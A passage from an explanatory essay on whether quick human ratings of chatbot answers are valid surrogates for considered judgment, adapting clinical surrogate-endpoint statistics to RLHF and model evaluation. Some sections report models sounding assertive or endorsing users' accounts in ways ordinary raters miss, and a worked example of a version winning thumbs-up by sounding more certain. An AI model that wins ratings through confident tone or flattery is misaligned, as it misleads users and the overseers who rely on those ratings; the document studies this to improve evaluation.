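All of these protocols assume that careful judgment will produce a reasonably stable verdict, but sixty years of behavioral research gives reason to doubt this. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

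People may form a preference only when someone asks for it, even on questions they care about. They may choose A over B but score B higher, or react differently to "90 percent survival" and "10 percent mortality". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much RLHF data has the same weakness, particularly on contested questions of value. If so, a longer protocol may lead raters to construct a different preference, with no guarantee that it is closer to what they really want. For example, raters asked to think about fairness may favor a different answer from raters asked to think about usefulness.

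The objection is weaker when one response is plainly better, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. An answer that gives a dangerous dose of a drug is bad whatever the wording of the question. A constructed preference can also be informative. If a rater chooses A in 75 percent of contexts, developers can treat that as a weak preference for A, as long as the choice varies with relevant considerations and not with the order of the answers.

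One can also reply that the protocol defines the endpoint, so considered judgment is whatever verdict the chosen judges give under the stated conditions, whether or not they held it beforehand. This makes validation possible, but the result is only as valuable as the reasons for choosing that protocol. If two equally defensible protocols favor different model versions, the developer has two endpoints and should report both.

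Sometimes more than one answer is acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters select every rating they consider reasonable. They define the target as the set of options a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully.

Forcing raters to choose a single answer can change the result considerably. Suppose 40 percent of raters think only "helpful" fits an answer, 20 percent think only "unhelpful" does, and the remaining 40 percent would accept either. If they must pick one, the share who select "helpful" could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, depending on how the last group chooses. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments, the model they selected by the usual validation method performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected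 after allowing for this ambiguity.

### Whose judgment counts

The choice of judges also depends on what authority their verdicts have. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or a community's opinions, or have authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. The two kinds of evidence call for different people and methods.

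| Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit | Example of a question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually as error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the result |
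| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | By a fair decision rule, such as a majority vote |

The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences", and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic researchers training another early assistant mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne classes the OpenAI project as extension and the Anthropic project as evidence.

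Either approach can be reasonable, but mixing them can defeat the purpose. If a company wants to learn what a community finds offensive, it shouldn't remove the annotators who disagree with its staff. Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and choosing the annotators' role for each one. In the tax example, qualified accountants could judge whether the answer is correct, and a sample of taxpayers could judge whether they can use it. For politically contested questions, Coyne favors giving authority to a representative group, because reasonable people will continue to disagree and the company has no special standing to decide for them.

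### When the immediate reaction is the goal

Some quick ratings measure the outcome directly instead of standing in for something else. If a developer wants a chatbot's jokes to amuse people, the outcome is whether people are amused at the time, which they can judge without an expert. The same may apply to the tone of a greeting or the enjoyment of a story. In these cases, the developer needs to check only that the rating accurately measures the user's reaction.

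The exception covers fewer cases than it seems to. A contractor paid to compare two jokes is still standing in for the users the jokes are meant to amuse. A cheerful tone may please people on the first day but irritate them after a month, in which case a first-day rating is a surrogate for lasting satisfaction. Entertaining answers can also contain factual claims, which need to be judged separately.

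Coyne argues that the final decision on tone belongs largely to the designers, not automatically to users, because the designers own the product and have an interest in how it sounds. On that view, users' reactions are useful evidence of what customers like, but a company may reasonably choose a more formal style than the one that gets the most clicks.

### Testing whether the endpoint is measurable

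Before comparing quick ratings with considered judgments, a developer should check whether the considered judgments are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four tests. Researchers can ask the same question again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answer options, or ask about different cases that involve the same value. Judgments that change under these tests are a poor standard for quick ratings, or any other substitute, to match.

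They applied two of the tests to existing collections of human ratings. In PRISM, where some people had rated exactly the same exchange more than once, they found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and sorted them into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
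- **Constructed preferences (14 cases).** A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced once and evasive the other time.
- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases).** A reply that merely repeated the user's words received 47 and 1, probably because the rater hadn't read it properly the first time.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case).** Someone gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

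These proportions describe only ratings that had already proved inconsistent. The researchers also sorted them partly by content, treating widely varying ratings of a routine greeting as a sign that the person had no preference. The proportions therefore don't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data generally.

The other collection, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. For pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated harm 13.2 points higher, on average, than those who were less consistent. The paper's summary gives 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, but if the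 two groups are about equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about half that much.

Filtering changes the endpoint but may not improve it. An annotator who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could produce part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models. Consistency tests also can't detect when raters interpret the question differently from one another, as long as each sticks to one interpretation. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting may both be consistent. Interviews can reveal these differences, as can comparing how different groups answer particular items.

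*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their own judgments of ordinary chatbot answers. Ten people compared pairs of responses to their own queries, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

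Inconsistency of this kind limits how well any quick rating can appear to perform. Statisticians describe the limit in terms of reliability, the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of S × reliability of T)

If each comparison is a choice between two options and people pick either side about equally often, 68 percent agreement corresponds to a reliability of 0.36 (twice 0.68, minus 1). If considered judgments were no more repeatable than that, even a quick rating that had no random error and tracked the underlying judgment perfectly would correlate at only 0.60 (√0.36) with a single considered verdict. A developer who ignored this limit might reject an excellent substitute because its correlation looked mediocre.

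With only 75 comparisons, the limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75. A slower protocol may also produce more repeatable verdicts than these ordinary preferences, so developers need to measure the reliability of their own verdicts. They can raise it by averaging several verdicts. If the errors are independent, averaging five verdicts raises the reliability from 0.36 to 0.74 and the limit from 0.60 to 0.86.

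The right repeat measurement depends on whose judgment the endpoint represents. A user's own verdict should be stable when the same user judges again, and a verdict that represents expert opinion should also be stable when another expert judges. For the final version of TASTE, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these labels 77 percent of the time. A more common measure of agreement gave 83 percent but covered only 50 of the pairs.

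Performance can exceed both figures. Under the assumptions used for the *GDPval* experts, 77 percent agreement implies that a perfect judge would match the labels about 87 percent of the time. This estimate applies only to pairs that the researchers chose because they were clear, and agreement on ordinary pairs was much lower.

When the endpoint is a community's opinion, individuals needn't agree. The developer should instead check that a second random sample gives roughly the same split. If repeated verdicts agree hardly more often than chance, the developer can't validate quick ratings against them, and needs to ask a narrower question, give the judges better information or use more judges.

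## Testing quick ratings against considered judgment on the same responses

A developer whose considered judgments are reasonably consistent can collect them for responses that also have quick ratings and compare the two, usually with a correlation or a percentage of agreement. Both measure response-level association, meaning how well the quick rating of a response predicts the considered judgment of the same response. Doctors had this kind of evidence for HDL cholesterol and extra heartbeats, but they couldn't tell from it whether changing either one would help patients.

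Developers can run a stronger test if they pair quick ratings with considered judgments on responses from both the old and new versions of a model. They can then check whether a thumbs-up predicts a favorable considered judgment as reliably for the new version as for the old one.

### Collecting paired verdicts

Both versions should answer the same prompts, drawn at random from those that users send. Quick raters can rate all the answers, while judges who deliberate assess a random sample. The sample has to include answers that the raters disliked, or the developer can't learn how many good answers the raters reject. The judges shouldn't know which version produced an answer or how the raters scored it.

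Different people should normally give the quick rating and the considered judgment, because a hurried first answer can influence a later one, as it seems to have done in the experiment with news headlines. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not detect when researchers had swapped their preferences, so a judge shown an earlier choice may defend it even if they never made it.

Checking a response for errors can also change the quick rating a person gives it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group to rate the overall quality of responses and another to check for specific errors before rating quality. The second group's quality scores tracked the errors more closely. Those scores may have been better, but an ordinary rater would not have given them.

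If a study's final measure is the user's own later opinion, the same person has to rate twice, and some ratings will change for no particular reason. In the browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, users changed their relevance ratings for 54 of the 71 conversations they rated twice, lowering 36 and raising 18. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, as seen when people repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A study of hindsight therefore needs a comparison group who rate again after the same delay without any new experience of the advice.

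The quick ratings should also come from people working as they normally would, which often means not reading everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse. The annotators spent a measurable time on only 55 percent of the words in the responses. Some of the rest were words that readers normally skip, such as "the", but annotators also skipped more towards the end of a response, especially one they went on to reject. An error in the last paragraph may therefore affect the considered judgment but not the quick rating.

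Reading time alone is a poor measure of how carefully annotators judge. Those who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315), perhaps because the choices were harder. A protocol for considered judgment should therefore specify both how long judges have and what they must do, such as read to the end and check each factual claim.

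### An early dataset of fast and slow judgments

The first large attempt to collect pairs of fast and slow judgments shows that a slow protocol can easily turn out not to be slow enough. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether algorithms could learn to predict slow judgments mostly from fast ones. They collected over 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks.

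In one task, participants answered Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms). They had 15 seconds to give a probability, another 60 to revise it, and then another 180, and they couldn't look anything up. In the other task, they judged whether claims by American politicians and journalists were true. They had successive periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds and could use a search engine. The slowest judgments therefore took at most about four minutes on the Fermi questions and eight on the political claims.

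The researchers scored each algorithm by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the probability it predicted and the probability the person finally gave. A lower score means the predictions were closer to the person's final answers.

| Prediction method | Fermi questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50 percent | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, all training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
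| Best algorithm, about 3 percent of slow judgments kept in training | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Assume everyone ends up certain of the truth | 0.216 | 0.242 |

On the Fermi questions, the best algorithm cut the error by 29 percent compared with always guessing 50 percent. It kept about two-thirds of that improvement when the researchers hid nearly all the slow judgments during training, which suggests that quick judgments can supplement a small number of slow ones. But these results don't show how well a person's quick answer predicts their own slow one, because for most of the slow judgments in the test, the researchers had also removed the same person's quick answer to the question. The algorithms therefore relied largely on other people's answers.

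Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unsuitable for the purpose, chiefly because the fast and slow judgments differed too little. The slow ones were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Participants could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took under 30 seconds. The typical participant answered only five questions in a task, which was too few to distinguish skill from luck. There were also too few questions overall for the algorithms to learn which kinds people find hard. The researchers recommended practice questions, more judgments per person, and tasks in which each extra bit of work improves the answer slightly. They had also tried asking researchers how useful machine learning papers were to their own work, but found too few volunteers.

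When quick and slow verdicts agree closely, the quick ones may be good or the slow ones may have involved little extra thought. The last row of the table suggests the second explanation here. Predicting that people would end up certain of the right answer was less accurate than always guessing 50 percent, so many were still unsure or wrong when their time ran out. A developer can check for this by planting known errors in some responses and seeing whether the considered judges find them.

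### Errors that quick raters miss

Larger gaps appear when the second judge actually checks the facts. Hosking and colleagues instructed several 2023 language models to answer in different styles, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors with the help of Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Style of response | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
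|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, although the researchers found the most there. A separate group's ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. A developer who relied on the crowd would have concluded that a more assertive model was more accurate.

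The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the difference between the error rates they found, 20.3 and 24.6 percent, amounts to a couple of responses and may be chance. They also knew what they were looking for. Neither problem could plausibly explain why they found eleven times as many errors as the crowd did in assertive responses. The error rates come from models that developers have long since replaced.

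More recent models raise a similar problem in emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to people's posts about their troubles, sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a therapist. The "friend" more often endorsed the writer's account of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame. Ordinary raters rated the two about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). When asked to look for endorsement, a majority of them spotted it in 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

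These raters used much the same checklist as the trained annotators, so the study mainly compares levels of expertise rather than amounts of time. The two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement and didn't judge which reply was better overall. Agreeing with someone who has been treated badly may be the right response. The study therefore shows that helpfulness ratings can miss a change in a model's behavior, but it doesn't show that they favored the worse reply.

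In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts marked responses as perfect or imperfect, and participants rated how confident they would feel following a response and how difficult it would be. The participants' ratings differed significantly between models, but not between perfect and imperfect responses. Participants could apparently judge how easy the advice was to follow but not whether it was right.

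### Prentice's conditions

These comparisons all measure whether two sets of people agree about responses. Prentice instead asked whether a surrogate leads to the right conclusion about a treatment, and he required it to "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, sets out the criteria as four conditions. As before, Z is the model version, S is the quick rating and T is the considered judgment. P(T | Z) is the probability of each considered judgment given the model version.

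1. The version affects considered judgment: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
2. The version affects quick ratings: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. Quick ratings are related to considered judgment: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Once the quick rating is known, the version tells us nothing more about considered judgment: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth is the capture condition. Prentice originally stated it for outcomes that occur over time, such as deaths. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that he required the rate of the outcome at any moment to depend on the surrogate's history up to then, and not also on the treatment.

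For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the condition means that liked responses from both versions are equally likely to win considered approval, and so are disliked ones. Approval of either version is then

P(approved | Z) = P(approved | liked) × P(liked | Z) + P(approved | disliked) × P(disliked | Z)

The version affects only the share of responses that are liked. If the two versions get the same share of thumbs-up, they must have the same rate of considered approval. If the new version gets a larger share, and liked responses are more likely to be approved, its approval rate must be higher.

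With a longer scale, the developer has to compare how many responses receive each rating, because approval can change while the average rating stays the same. Suppose considered judges approve 10 percent of responses rated 1, 60 percent of those rated 3 and 70 percent of those rated 5. A new version moves a tenth of all responses from 3 down to 1 and another tenth from 3 up to 5. The average rating doesn't change, but overall approval falls by 4 percentage points, because the first move lowers it by 5 points and the second raises it by only 1. This happens even though capture holds perfectly.

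The first two conditions are awkward in practice. To show that the choice of version affects considered judgment, the developer needs enough considered judgments to compare the versions directly, and a surrogate is supposed to avoid that expense. If two versions are equally good, the first condition fails however well the quick rating works.

### A worked example

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of an old version's responses. Considered judges approve 80 percent of the liked responses and 30 percent of the disliked ones, so overall approval is

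0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60, or 60 percent.

A new version gets a thumbs-up for 70 percent of its responses. If capture holds, the old approval rates still apply:

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.65, or 65 percent.

But suppose the new version gained some of its thumbs-up by sounding more certain, and only 65 percent of its liked responses survive reflection. Approval of the disliked ones stays at 30 percent. Then

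0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.545, or 54.5 percent.

Ratings have risen by 10 points while considered approval has fallen by 5.5. A developer who looked only at the new version's responses might not notice a problem, because judges still approve liked responses more than twice as often as disliked ones. The correlation between the quick and considered verdicts has weakened from 0.50 to 0.32 but is still clearly positive.

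Approval fell by 5.5 points overall. At the old approval rates, the extra thumbs-up would have raised it by 5 points, but the weaker link between ratings and approval lowered it by 10.5. Liked responses make up 70 percent of the total, and each is now 15 points less likely to win approval (0.70 × 15 = 10.5).

In 1992 the statistician Laurence Freedman and colleagues proposed summarizing such results as the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

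proportion explained = (β − β_S) / β

Here β is the version's total effect on considered judgment, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the quick rating. If capture holds, β_S is 0 and the proportion is 1. In the example, β is −5.5 and β_S is −10.5, so the proportion is 5 divided by −5.5, or −0.91. The result can be negative, unlike a true proportion, because the two parts of the effect can have opposite signs, so neither has to be a fraction of the total.

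Changing how many of the new version's liked responses survive reflection shows how erratic the measure is.

| Liked responses approved on reflection | Overall approval | Change from old version | Difference from the 65% predicted | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68.5% | +8.5 points | +3.5 points | 0.59 |
| 80% | 65.0% | +5.0 points | 0 | 1.00 |
| 74% | 60.8% | +0.8 points | −4.2 points | 6.25 |
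| 65% | 54.5% | −5.5 points | −10.5 points | −0.91 |

The proportion is as large as 6.25 because its denominator, the total effect, is close to zero. If the total effect were exactly zero, the proportion would be undefined. The proportion also depends on how we adjust for the rating. If we value the extra thumbs-up at the new version's approval rates instead of the old version's, the last row splits into +3.5 and −9, and the proportion becomes −0.64.

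Real trials have the same problem. Molenberghs reports that when time without disease progression was used as a surrogate for survival in advanced ovarian cancer, the proportion explained was 1.34 (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 1.95). In advanced colorectal cancer it was 0.51, with an interval too wide to be informative (−4.97 to 5.99). A schizophrenia study produced an estimate of −0.94 with an infinitely wide interval.

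The difference from the prediction, in the fourth column, is far more useful. It is in the same units as approval, stays meaningful when the total effect is small, and directly shows how far off the developer would be if they trusted the ratings.

### Measuring the shortfall

To estimate that difference, the developer first uses paired verdicts on the old version to find the approval rate for each rating, here 80 percent for liked responses and 30 percent for disliked ones. The developer then collects considered judgments on a random sample of the new version's responses, counts each approval as 1 and each rejection as 0, and subtracts the approval rate for that response's rating. A liked response that judges reject scores 0 − 0.80 = −0.80, and a disliked one that they approve scores 1 − 0.30 = +0.70. The average of these residuals estimates the new version's actual approval rate minus the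 rate predicted from its ratings.

Landesberg and Narayan apply this test to AI evaluation. They estimated how quick scores relate to considered verdicts using one model's answers to 4,961 prompts, then checked that relationship on other versions. The average residual was close to zero for a near-copy of the model, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. It was −0.31 for a version deliberately made unhelpful, which means the quick scores greatly overstated its quality. AI models gave both the scores and the verdicts, so the result shows that the test can detect a gross failure, but not how human thumbs-up ratings would perform.

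Landesberg and Narayan point out that an average residual of zero is a weaker requirement than capture. If judges approved 74 percent of the new version's liked responses and 44 percent of its disliked ones, overall approval would be 65 percent, exactly as predicted, even though both rates had changed. An average residual of zero is enough for deciding whether to release the version to the same users, but it could mislead a developer who plans to train on the ratings, because a thumbs-up now separates good responses from bad ones less well. They suggest checking the residuals separately for low, middle and high scores.

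The number of considered judgments needed depends mainly on how small a shortfall the developer wants to detect. For a test at the usual 5 percent level (two-sided) with an 80 percent chance of detecting a shortfall d,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where SD is the standard deviation of the residuals, about 0.48 in this example. Detecting the shortfall of 10.5 points takes about 165 considered judgments. Detecting one of 5 points takes about 720, because halving the shortfall roughly quadruples the sample. At $86 each, the wage cost of an expert's first comparison in *GDPval*, that would be about $14,000 and $62,000.

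These figures assume that the developer knows the old version's approval rates precisely. If those rates also come from a new sample of the same size, the test needs about 290 judgments per version for the larger shortfall and 1,280 for the smaller. The judgments should also come from different prompts and a reasonable number of judges. Ten verdicts from one accountant on similar tax questions contain less information than ten independent verdicts.

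### What a failed or passed test means

A rating can fail the capture condition and still be useful. Suppose 50 percent of an old version's answers are good, and 70 percent of a new version's are. Considered judges approve all the good answers and none of the bad ones, while quick raters give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones from either version. The share of thumbs-up then rises from 50 to 62 percent, so the new version still gets the higher rating.

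Good answers make up 80 percent of the old version's liked answers and 90 percent of the new version's, because the new version writes fewer bad answers for raters to like by mistake. Applying the old version's approval rates to the new version predicts that considered approval will rise from 50 to 57 percent, but it actually rises to 70. Capture fails even though the raters have no bias towards either version and correctly favor the better one. All human ratings contain some random error, so a large enough sample will often reject strict capture for this reason alone.

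Medical statisticians have also come to see the condition as too strict. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and the checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. A developer should therefore look at how far, and in which direction, considered approval differs from what the ratings predicted. If considered approval is higher, the ratings only underestimated it. A shortfall is more serious, particularly if it cancels the predicted gain.

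A test may fail to reject capture because it had too little data, which medical researchers have often overlooked. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, states the fourth condition as requiring the treatment's effect to become "statistically insignificant" after adjusting for the surrogate. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* declared the condition satisfied because the remaining effects of treatment on survival had P values above 0.10. By that standard, a flawed surrogate is more likely to pass in a small study than in a large one. In the thumbs-up example, a developer who collected only 50 considered judgments would miss the 10.5-point shortfall about two times in three.

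An equivalence test avoids this by requiring the developer to show that any shortfall is small. The developer decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the confidence interval excludes differences that large. Chi and colleagues used this method for their helpfulness ratings, with a limit of half a point in either direction. The difference was 0.10, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so they could conclude that raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful.

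In the thumbs-up example, 5 points is a natural limit because a shortfall that large would cancel the gain the ratings predict. With 720 considered judgments, the 95 percent interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out a 5-point shortfall. With 165, the interval extends about 7 points, so even an estimate of zero wouldn't rule one out.

Even if quick ratings pass the test convincingly, the result applies only to the two versions and the kinds of prompts the developer tested. The next version may get thumbs-up ratings for different reasons, so a developer who wants to rely on ratings for future releases also needs evidence from many past comparisons.

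## Testing whether gains in ratings predict gains in considered judgment

Some patients with breast cancer take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumor. If pathologists then find no invasive cancer in the breast or lymph nodes, doctors call this a pathological complete response. Researchers had proposed it as a surrogate for survival because they can measure it soon after surgery. Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer*, tested the idea on 12 trials with 11,955 patients.

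Patients with a complete response died at 36 percent of the rate of other patients (95 percent confidence interval 31 to 42 percent), and their rate of relapse, progression or death was 48 percent of the other patients' rate. The researchers then asked whether treatments that produced more complete responses also kept more patients alive. Across ten randomized comparisons, differences in the rate of complete response accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in the treatments' effects on survival (confidence interval 0 to 70 percent). For survival without relapse or progression, they accounted for 3 percent (0 to 25 percent).

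A complete response was good news for a patient, but a drug company couldn't assume that a drug that produced more of them would save more lives. Developers choosing between model versions face the same problem. Even if they know that people usually approve of liked answers on reflection, they still need to know whether a version with more liked answers will also do better on considered judgment. This depends on trial-level association, which is how well the gain in quick ratings from one version to another predicts the gain in considered judgment, across many trials.

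The breast cancer result leaves open whether complete responses are a useful surrogate, because in most of the comparisons the two treatments' response rates differed by only 1 to 11 percentage points, which left little variation from which to detect a relationship. In the one trial with a large difference, 20 points, the treatment with the higher response rate also raised five-year survival without relapse or progression by 13 points, although extra treatment after surgery may have contributed. *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* reports a similarly weak relationship across 12 trials, where response rates differed by at most 10 points. A developer whose past updates all changed ratings by about the same amount would also have difficulty detecting whether gains in ratings predict gains in considered judgment.

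### Why a rating can predict good answers but not good updates

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains how a surrogate can predict patients' survival without predicting how treatments affect it. A drug may have effects that bypass the surrogate, as torcetrapib probably did, or the surrogate may only be a marker of healthier patients, as HDL seems to be.

Differences in prompt difficulty can create a similar link between quick ratings and considered judgment. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. Users like 90 percent of answers to easy prompts and considered judges approve 90 percent, while both figures are 40 percent for hard prompts. Suppose too that, among answers to equally difficult prompts, judges approve liked and disliked answers at the same rate. Judges will still approve 75 percent of liked answers overall and only 47 percent of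 disliked ones, because more of the liked answers are to easy prompts. An update that makes the model more charming could then raise the share of thumbs-up on every kind of prompt without improving considered judgment. This problem arises when users rate single answers, and having raters compare two answers to the same prompt avoids it.

Doctors may also change a patient's treatment after seeing the surrogate. If patients with remaining cancer receive stronger drugs after surgery, they may live as long as those whose cancer disappeared, and the advantage of the better initial treatment will vanish. Similarly, users who dislike an answer may ask again and get a better one, so two versions with different shares of thumbs-up could leave users equally satisfied by the end of the conversation.

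Some surrogates do predict the effects of treatments. Buyse and colleagues report that in trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, effects on survival without recurrence accounted for 85 percent (67 to 100 percent) of the variation in effects on overall survival. This estimate excludes one outlying trial.

### One pair of gains per trial

The usual way to measure trial-level association comes from a group of statisticians that included Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, credit the group's 2000 paper with distinguishing it from association among individuals. In the version that Molenberghs presents, each trial i has two equations, which here describe the quick rating and considered judgment of response j:

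S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

The μ terms are the old version's averages. When Z changes from 0 to 1, the average quick rating rises by α_i and the average considered judgment by β_i. The ε terms are the differences between individual responses and their version's average. The correlation between the two ε terms measures response-level association, while the correlation between α and β across trials measures trial-level association. Researchers usually report its square:

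R²_trial = correlation(α, β)²

This is the share of the variation in β that a straight-line prediction from α accounts for. At 1, the gain in quick ratings exactly determines the gain in considered judgment, and at 0, the prediction is no better than using the average β every time.

Either association can be the stronger one. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, Molenberghs used vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year. R² was 0.69 for the treatment effects and 0.48 among patients. The method can also give a usable answer when the proportion explained is too uncertain to be informative, as it was for advanced colorectal cancer. The trial-level R² there was 0.57, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.72.

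With only one trial, a developer can divide β by α and hope that the next update will have the same ratio. Molenberghs calls this "regression through the origin, based on one point". Molenberghs got more points from the eye trial by treating each of its 36 medical centers as a separate trial. Developers could also split one comparison of versions by language or subject. But every part would test the same update, so the results would show whether ratings predict where that update helps most, not whether they predict which future updates will be good.

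Even a precisely known R² leaves considerable doubt about a new update. The standard deviation of the prediction error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of β, so an R² of 0.5 reduces the uncertainty by only 29 percent, and halving it requires an R² of 0.75. Errors in measuring the past trials and the new update's ratings add to the uncertainty.

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest gain on a surrogate (here, quick ratings) that predicts a gain on the true endpoint (considered judgment) with a stated confidence. If the threshold were 6 points, a developer could be confident that an update that gained 8 points in ratings would also gain in considered judgment, but not that an update that gained 3 would. Collecting more data can lower the threshold only so far, because some of the variation in considered judgment is unrelated to ratings.

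### What health agencies require

IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medical treatments, set numerical standards for surrogates in cancer trials in *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011). It accepts a surrogate as valid if the correlation between treatment effects is at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), and it expects the lower end of the confidence interval to reach that level. It rejects a surrogate if the correlation is 0.7 or less. Between these figures, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect. A new drug passes if the entire 95 percent confidence interval for its effect on the surrogate lies above the threshold. If only the 80 percent interval does, IQWiG draws a weaker conclusion.

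On Lassere and colleagues' estimates alone, systolic blood pressure would fail IQWiG's cancer standard and diastolic pressure would fall in its middle band. They found R² values of 0.41 for systolic pressure and 0.64 for diastolic pressure, which correspond to correlations of 0.64 and 0.80.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has no such cutoff. According to guidance from its support unit, a minimum correlation may be unnecessary, and analysts should focus on the predicted effect and its uncertainty. In 2026, Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues compared the agencies' positions for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Their paper, *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, found that IQWiG was the only agency with a numerical minimum and that experts had not agreed on criteria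 for validating a surrogate.

NICE's approach is more useful to a developer because a prediction with an interval shows whether a particular update is likely to help. A correlation of 0.8 doesn't show this, because the answer also depends on the size of the gain in ratings. A very large gain may make an update a safe choice even if the correlation is mediocre, and a tiny gain may leave it doubtful even if the correlation is excellent.

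The task force also recommends methods that allow for sampling error in both treatment effects. It considers ordinary unweighted regression unsuitable because that method treats each trial's estimates as exact. Yet few of the drug assessments it examined used trial-level evidence, mainly because too few trials had been completed.

Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated how often a good surrogate would pass IQWiG's tests. They set the correlation at 0.85 and assumed that each drug reduced the rates of death and disease progression by 30 percent. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, the threshold method produced the stronger conclusion only about 40 percent of the time. The correlation-based method did worse in every scenario. Both researchers work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim,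 which would benefit from looser standards, but five trials are very few for estimating a correlation by any method.

### Applying the method to AI products

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify adapts trial-level validation to AI products, counting each change to a product as one trial. The surrogate is an automated test of a system's answers, and the true endpoint is an effect on users, such as whether a support chatbot resolves their problems.

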